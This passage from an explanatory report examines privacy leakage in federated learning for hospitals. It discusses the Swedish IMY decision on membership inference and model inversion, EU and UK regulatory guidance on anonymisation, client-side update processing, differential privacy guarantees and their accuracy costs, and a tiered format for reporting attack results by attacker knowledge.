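In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. A provider would feed its own patients' records and some invented ones into the shared model, then train a second model to recognize how the first responds to records it was trained on. The provider would then use the second model on new records to pick out likely patients of the other provider. The attack works only if the two groups of patients are fairly similar.

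In model inversion, the attacker starts with an invented record and changes its values until the model predicts readmission with near certainty. According to IMY, such a record was probably in the training data. This is a weak inference, because a good model should give a high score to any patient with a high risk of readmission, including patients who were not in the training data.

The providers estimated that either attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work. Nobody measured how often one would succeed. IMY concluded that it could not rule out disclosure, and wrote in its English summary that obtaining the other party's data would be "possible, albeit cumbersome". Disclosure needs a legal basis, and Swedish law generally requires patient data to be kept secret. IMY did not assess whether an exception applied, and it limited its conclusion to this project.

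Later accounts make stronger claims about the decision than IMY's report does. Valadi and colleagues write that IMY found a risk of exposure through gradient inversion and that the project "was not extended" as a result. IMY's report doesn't mention gradient inversion or say that the project ended because of its finding. AI Sweden's *LeakPro enables collaboration around sensitive data* (2025) reports that IMY found it impossible to assess the probability of a leak, so the models had to count as personal data. This is also broader than IMY's conclusion.

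Both organizations have an interest in the outcome. Valadi and three of the paper's other authors work at Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company, and AI Sweden took part in the pilot. They reasonably complain that IMY reached its conclusion without a measured success rate. But Valadi and colleagues' experiments don't answer IMY's concern, because they tested a different attack on image networks, while the Swedish project used tables of patient data.

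The two providers continued to work on the question by joining LeakPro, a project to measure how likely a model is to leak its training data. *LEAKPRO*, from Sweden's innovation agency Vinnova, lists nearly 10 million kronor in funding and a completion date of November 2025. The project produced open-source software that covers federated learning, and one partner has used it in work with IMY.

### What regulators ask for

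Under European data protection law, data are anonymous if they don't relate to an identifiable person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, so the attacker's knowledge is part of the legal test.

The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain how to apply this test. The Board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the deadline for comments. The guidelines don't require zero risk, but the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice. Relevant factors include the cost and time of an attack, the extra information an attacker could obtain, and current and foreseeable technology.

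Several of the draft's points bear directly on gradient leakage:

- Data can be anonymous for one organization but not for another. An assessor may therefore reach different conclusions about a server and about another hospital in the same group.
- An attacker's means include any help it can easily hire, so a server operator's lack of expertise offers little protection.
- Assessors should be cautious about arguing that nobody has a motive to attack. Motives are hard to prove and can change.
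- Assessors can normally assume that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. A contract that forbids attacks has less weight than a law and should only supplement technical protection.
- A dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it. A low average is therefore not enough if a few people are highly exposed.

The draft allows either a contextual approach, which considers what each relevant organization can do, or a simplified approach, which ignores differences between those organizations. The simplified approach is easier and safer, but it may treat data as personal when they are anonymous for a particular recipient.

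It is unclear how the Swedish project would fare under the draft. A couple of weeks' work is little effort for valuable data, but both providers are public bodies bound by law, and no one knows how often the attacks would succeed. "Cannot be ruled out" is also a lower threshold for finding a risk than "more than insignificant", so the draft could lead to a different conclusion.

*Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing by the EU institutions' data protection supervisor and the Spanish data protection authority, applies the same law to model updates. It warns against assuming that updates are anonymous and calls for a case-by-case assessment when a system is being designed. It says that reconstruction is complicated and works for only a fraction of the training data, depending on the system.

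Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) recommends a "motivated intruder" test, which asks whether someone determined to identify people could do so. Its advice appears in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), part of a series by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The ICO tells organizations to consider attackers who see a single client's update, watch the model change over time, or manipulate the model. British organizations therefore can't leave active servers out of their risk assessments simply because Du and colleagues think research assumes them too often.

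The ICO's *Federated learning* guidance, which is under review, recommends combining federated learning with other protections. These include secure aggregation, differential privacy and homomorphic encryption, which lets a server combine updates without decrypting them.

### Processing updates before sending them

Clients can also alter their updates in simple ways, and may already use some of these to save bandwidth. Du and colleagues tested four such alterations in a simulation with 100 clients, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and two image networks. They simulated attacks by the server using a pixel search, a generator search and ROG, which was designed for altered gradients.

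| Technique | What the client does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Stores each entry with fewer bits | Best balance of privacy and accuracy |
| Sparsification | Sends only some of the entries | Generally effective |
| Perturbation | Adds random noise | Generally effective |
| Clipping | Shrinks updates above a fixed size | Almost no effect on the attacks |

Two bits per entry allow only four values, so many small differences between gradients disappear. Clipping fails because it shortens the update without changing its direction, which leaves cosine distance unchanged.

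Du and colleagues conclude that clients can "easily" defend themselves, but their standard for acceptable accuracy was lenient, allowing a drop of up to 30%. They also report the best setting for each technique, which a client would have to find without knowing which attack the server would use.

Other attacks weaken their conclusion but don't overturn it. FedLeak and SPEAR++ still worked on noisy updates, and the quantization that stopped FedLeak also ruined the model. LTI worked when clients sent only the sign of each entry, which is coarser than two-bit quantization. But that test used single images and a tiny network, so it doesn't show that two bits would fail to protect a ResNet-18.

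This kind of processing may therefore protect against known attacks, but it does not guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts. A client that relies on it has to retest it against new attacks.

### Why differential privacy doesn't depend on the attacker

Differential privacy limits what an update or a model can reveal, whatever attack someone uses. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible results,

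Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy requires a procedure to produce almost the same range of results with or without any one person's data. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee, and δ allows a tiny probability that that guarantee fails.

The formula doesn't depend on the attacker's knowledge, computing power or method. A generator or an auxiliary dataset can help an attacker interpret the result, but not recover information about a person that the procedure didn't release.

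Suppose an attacker believes there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. If δ is zero, seeing the result can multiply the odds by at most e^ε.

| ε | Highest possible belief, starting from 50% | Highest possible belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

An ε of 1 leaves considerable doubt, while an ε of 8 allows near certainty in the worst case, so Google's guarantees below 1 are strong. Even when ε is small, an attacker can still learn general facts, for example that older patients return to hospital more often, and apply them to someone whose age the attacker knows.

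In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022), Borja Balle, Giovanni Cherubin and Jamie Hayes studied an attacker with almost as much auxiliary information as possible. Their "informed adversary" knows the trained model, how it was trained, and every training record except one, which the adversary tries to reconstruct.

In the two-sample example from the first section, an informed adversary who knows the sample (2, 3) and its label can subtract that sample's share of the gradient and recover the other sample, (4, 1), exactly.

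Few real attackers know as much as the informed adversary, but a defence that works against that adversary also works against anyone who knows less. Balle and colleagues reconstructed the pictures this adversary was missing from ordinary trained classifiers, and found that differential privacy could prevent this with little loss of accuracy.

They also showed that reconstructing a record is harder than detecting membership. If an attacker could guess the missing record with probability κ before seeing the model, an ε guarantee with δ = 0 limits the probability afterwards to κ · e^ε. With ε = 8, a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a record could rise to about 30%, while a 1 in a trillion chance of guessing a detailed scan could rise only to about 3 in a billion. A weak guarantee can therefore protect a picture from reconstruction but do little to protect a short table row or to hide the fact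 that someone was a patient.

### What the guarantee costs

The procedure gets the guarantee by first clipping each person's contribution to a maximum size and then adding enough noise to hide any one contribution. Several experiments in earlier sections added noise without clipping, which does not provide the guarantee because one unusual record could produce a gradient much larger than the noise.

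The noise needed to hide one person stays the same however many people contribute, so it distorts the average less in a large group. Suppose a model has a million parameters and each contribution is clipped to a length of 1, which makes a typical entry about 0.001. The server adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every entry of the sum. After averaging over 10,000 contributors, the noise in each entry is 0.0005, half the size of a typical entry in one person's contribution. With 100 contributors, the noise is 0.05, which is 50 times the size of that entry.

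This is one reason differential privacy suits a keyboard with many users better than a small group of hospitals. The hospitals would also have to apply the privacy guarantee to individual patients rather than whole hospitals, since hiding one of two hospitals would take so much noise that the model would learn almost nothing. If the hospitals don't trust the server, each must add the noise itself or use a protocol that adds it inside secure aggregation.

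Differential privacy can reduce accuracy substantially. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) reported 81.4% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, a record at the time, compared with roughly 95% for ordinary training. Pretraining on other images helped a lot. On ImageNet, a pretrained model reached 86.7% with the same ε, only 4.3 percentage points below the best result without privacy. Google also improved its keyboard models by pretraining on public text. A hospital may find less public data similar to its own for pretraining.

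Every round of training also weakens the privacy guarantee. If each of 100 rounds has an ε of 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 10. More precise accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows with the number of rounds.

### Realistic or generous assumptions

Valadi and colleagues argue that assessors should test systems as people actually build them. They see the Swedish project as a warning that people may abandon promising systems because of attacks that work only in special conditions. They also cite research on poisoning attacks, in which clients send harmful updates. Several of these attacks had seemed highly effective but did much less damage under realistic conditions.

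Exaggerated fears can also lead to excessive defences. A hospital that adds too much noise may get a less accurate diagnostic model, which harms patients. Du and colleagues therefore recommend focusing protection on the most vulnerable stages of training and parts of the model.

The main argument for generous assumptions is that a client can't take back an update. The server can save it and attack it years later with better methods or with data that weren't available before. The EDPB warns that the risk of identification typically grows over time for both reasons. A diagnosis may remain sensitive for a patient's whole life, so a test against today's attacks covers only part of the time the data needs protection.

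Attackers can also easily get some information that seems out of reach. A server's operator may be able to calculate BatchNorm statistics from running averages, or may know the training settings from having written the software. Attackers may also obtain information from a data leak unrelated to federated learning.

Generous and realistic tests support different decisions. If an attack fails even with information that no server could get, the hospital has good grounds for using the system, at least until a better attack appears. If the attack succeeds only with such information, that is a poor reason to cancel the project, and the assessor has to find out which piece of information made the difference and whether the server could get it.

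### Reporting results by knowledge level

An assessor can show this by running the same attack several times, giving the attacker one more piece of knowledge each time. Suppose five hospitals train a chest X-ray classifier, and one of them runs the server. The model is a ResNet-18 with BatchNorm layers in training mode. In each round, every hospital takes one step on eight scans and sends its update and its BatchNorm running averages.

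The assessor simulates the first round five times, with different scans each time, and attacks all 25 updates, which cover 200 scans. For each reconstruction, the assessor uses a matching program to pick the private scan from 1,000 candidates. A random guess would be right once in 1,000 attempts. As a control, the assessor repeats every attack with an update from unrelated scans. Any successes in the control come from chance or the attacker's prior knowledge, not from the hospital's update.

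The results below are invented to show the format. Each row adds to the knowledge in the rows above it.

| What the attacker has | Can this server get it? | Scans identified, out of 200 | Identified in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic information and general knowledge of images | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Labels inferred from the update | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| A public collection of chest X-rays | Yes | 5 | 1 |
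| Exact BatchNorm statistics | Yes, from the running averages | 24 | 1 |
| Correct label for every scan | No | 27 | 1 |
| Freedom to alter the model | Only by breaking the agreement | 130 | 1 |

The hospitals should base their first step on the fourth row, because the server can get everything in that row and the attack identifies 12% of the scans. If the hospitals keep their running averages private, the figure should fall to about 2.5% (5 of 200), although the assessor should rerun the test to confirm this. The hospitals would then have to judge whether a common model for every site is worth the extra risk.

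The fifth row adds only three scans, so it matters little whether the server could know the labels. The last row shows a serious risk, which depends on whether the hospital that runs the server alters the model. That hospital has promised not to, but under the EDPB's draft such a promise can only supplement technical measures. The other hospitals could check each model before training on it, or a third party could run the server.

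Secure aggregation would change every row, because an honest server would see only the combined update from 40 scans. The assessor would have to repeat the tests on these sums and add a case in which some hospitals share their own updates with the server. If four of the five did so, the server could subtract their updates from the sum and recover the fifth hospital's update.

The assessor should give a margin of error even for a zero in the table. If an attack identifies none of 200 independent scans, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 300 patients in a collection of 20,000. The margin is somewhat wider here because scans from the same update are not fully independent. The assessor should also report the most exposed scans separately, since the legal test applies to every patient and earlier experiments found large differences between pictures.

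Success rates don't measure how much harm a leak would do, so AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2 expands successful AI privacy assessment tool* (2026) describes plans for the software to also report the number of people affected, their vulnerability and the legal consequences. In the X-ray example, the assessor could ask radiologists whether the reconstructions show the diagnosis. A reconstruction that shows no disease detail still reveals that the person was a patient if the matching program can identify them.

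The report needs a date and a list of the attacks tested, because a new attack could change any row. The hospitals can then change what they send in future rounds, but the server may still have the old updates. They should therefore leave a larger safety margin in the first round than today's results alone suggest.
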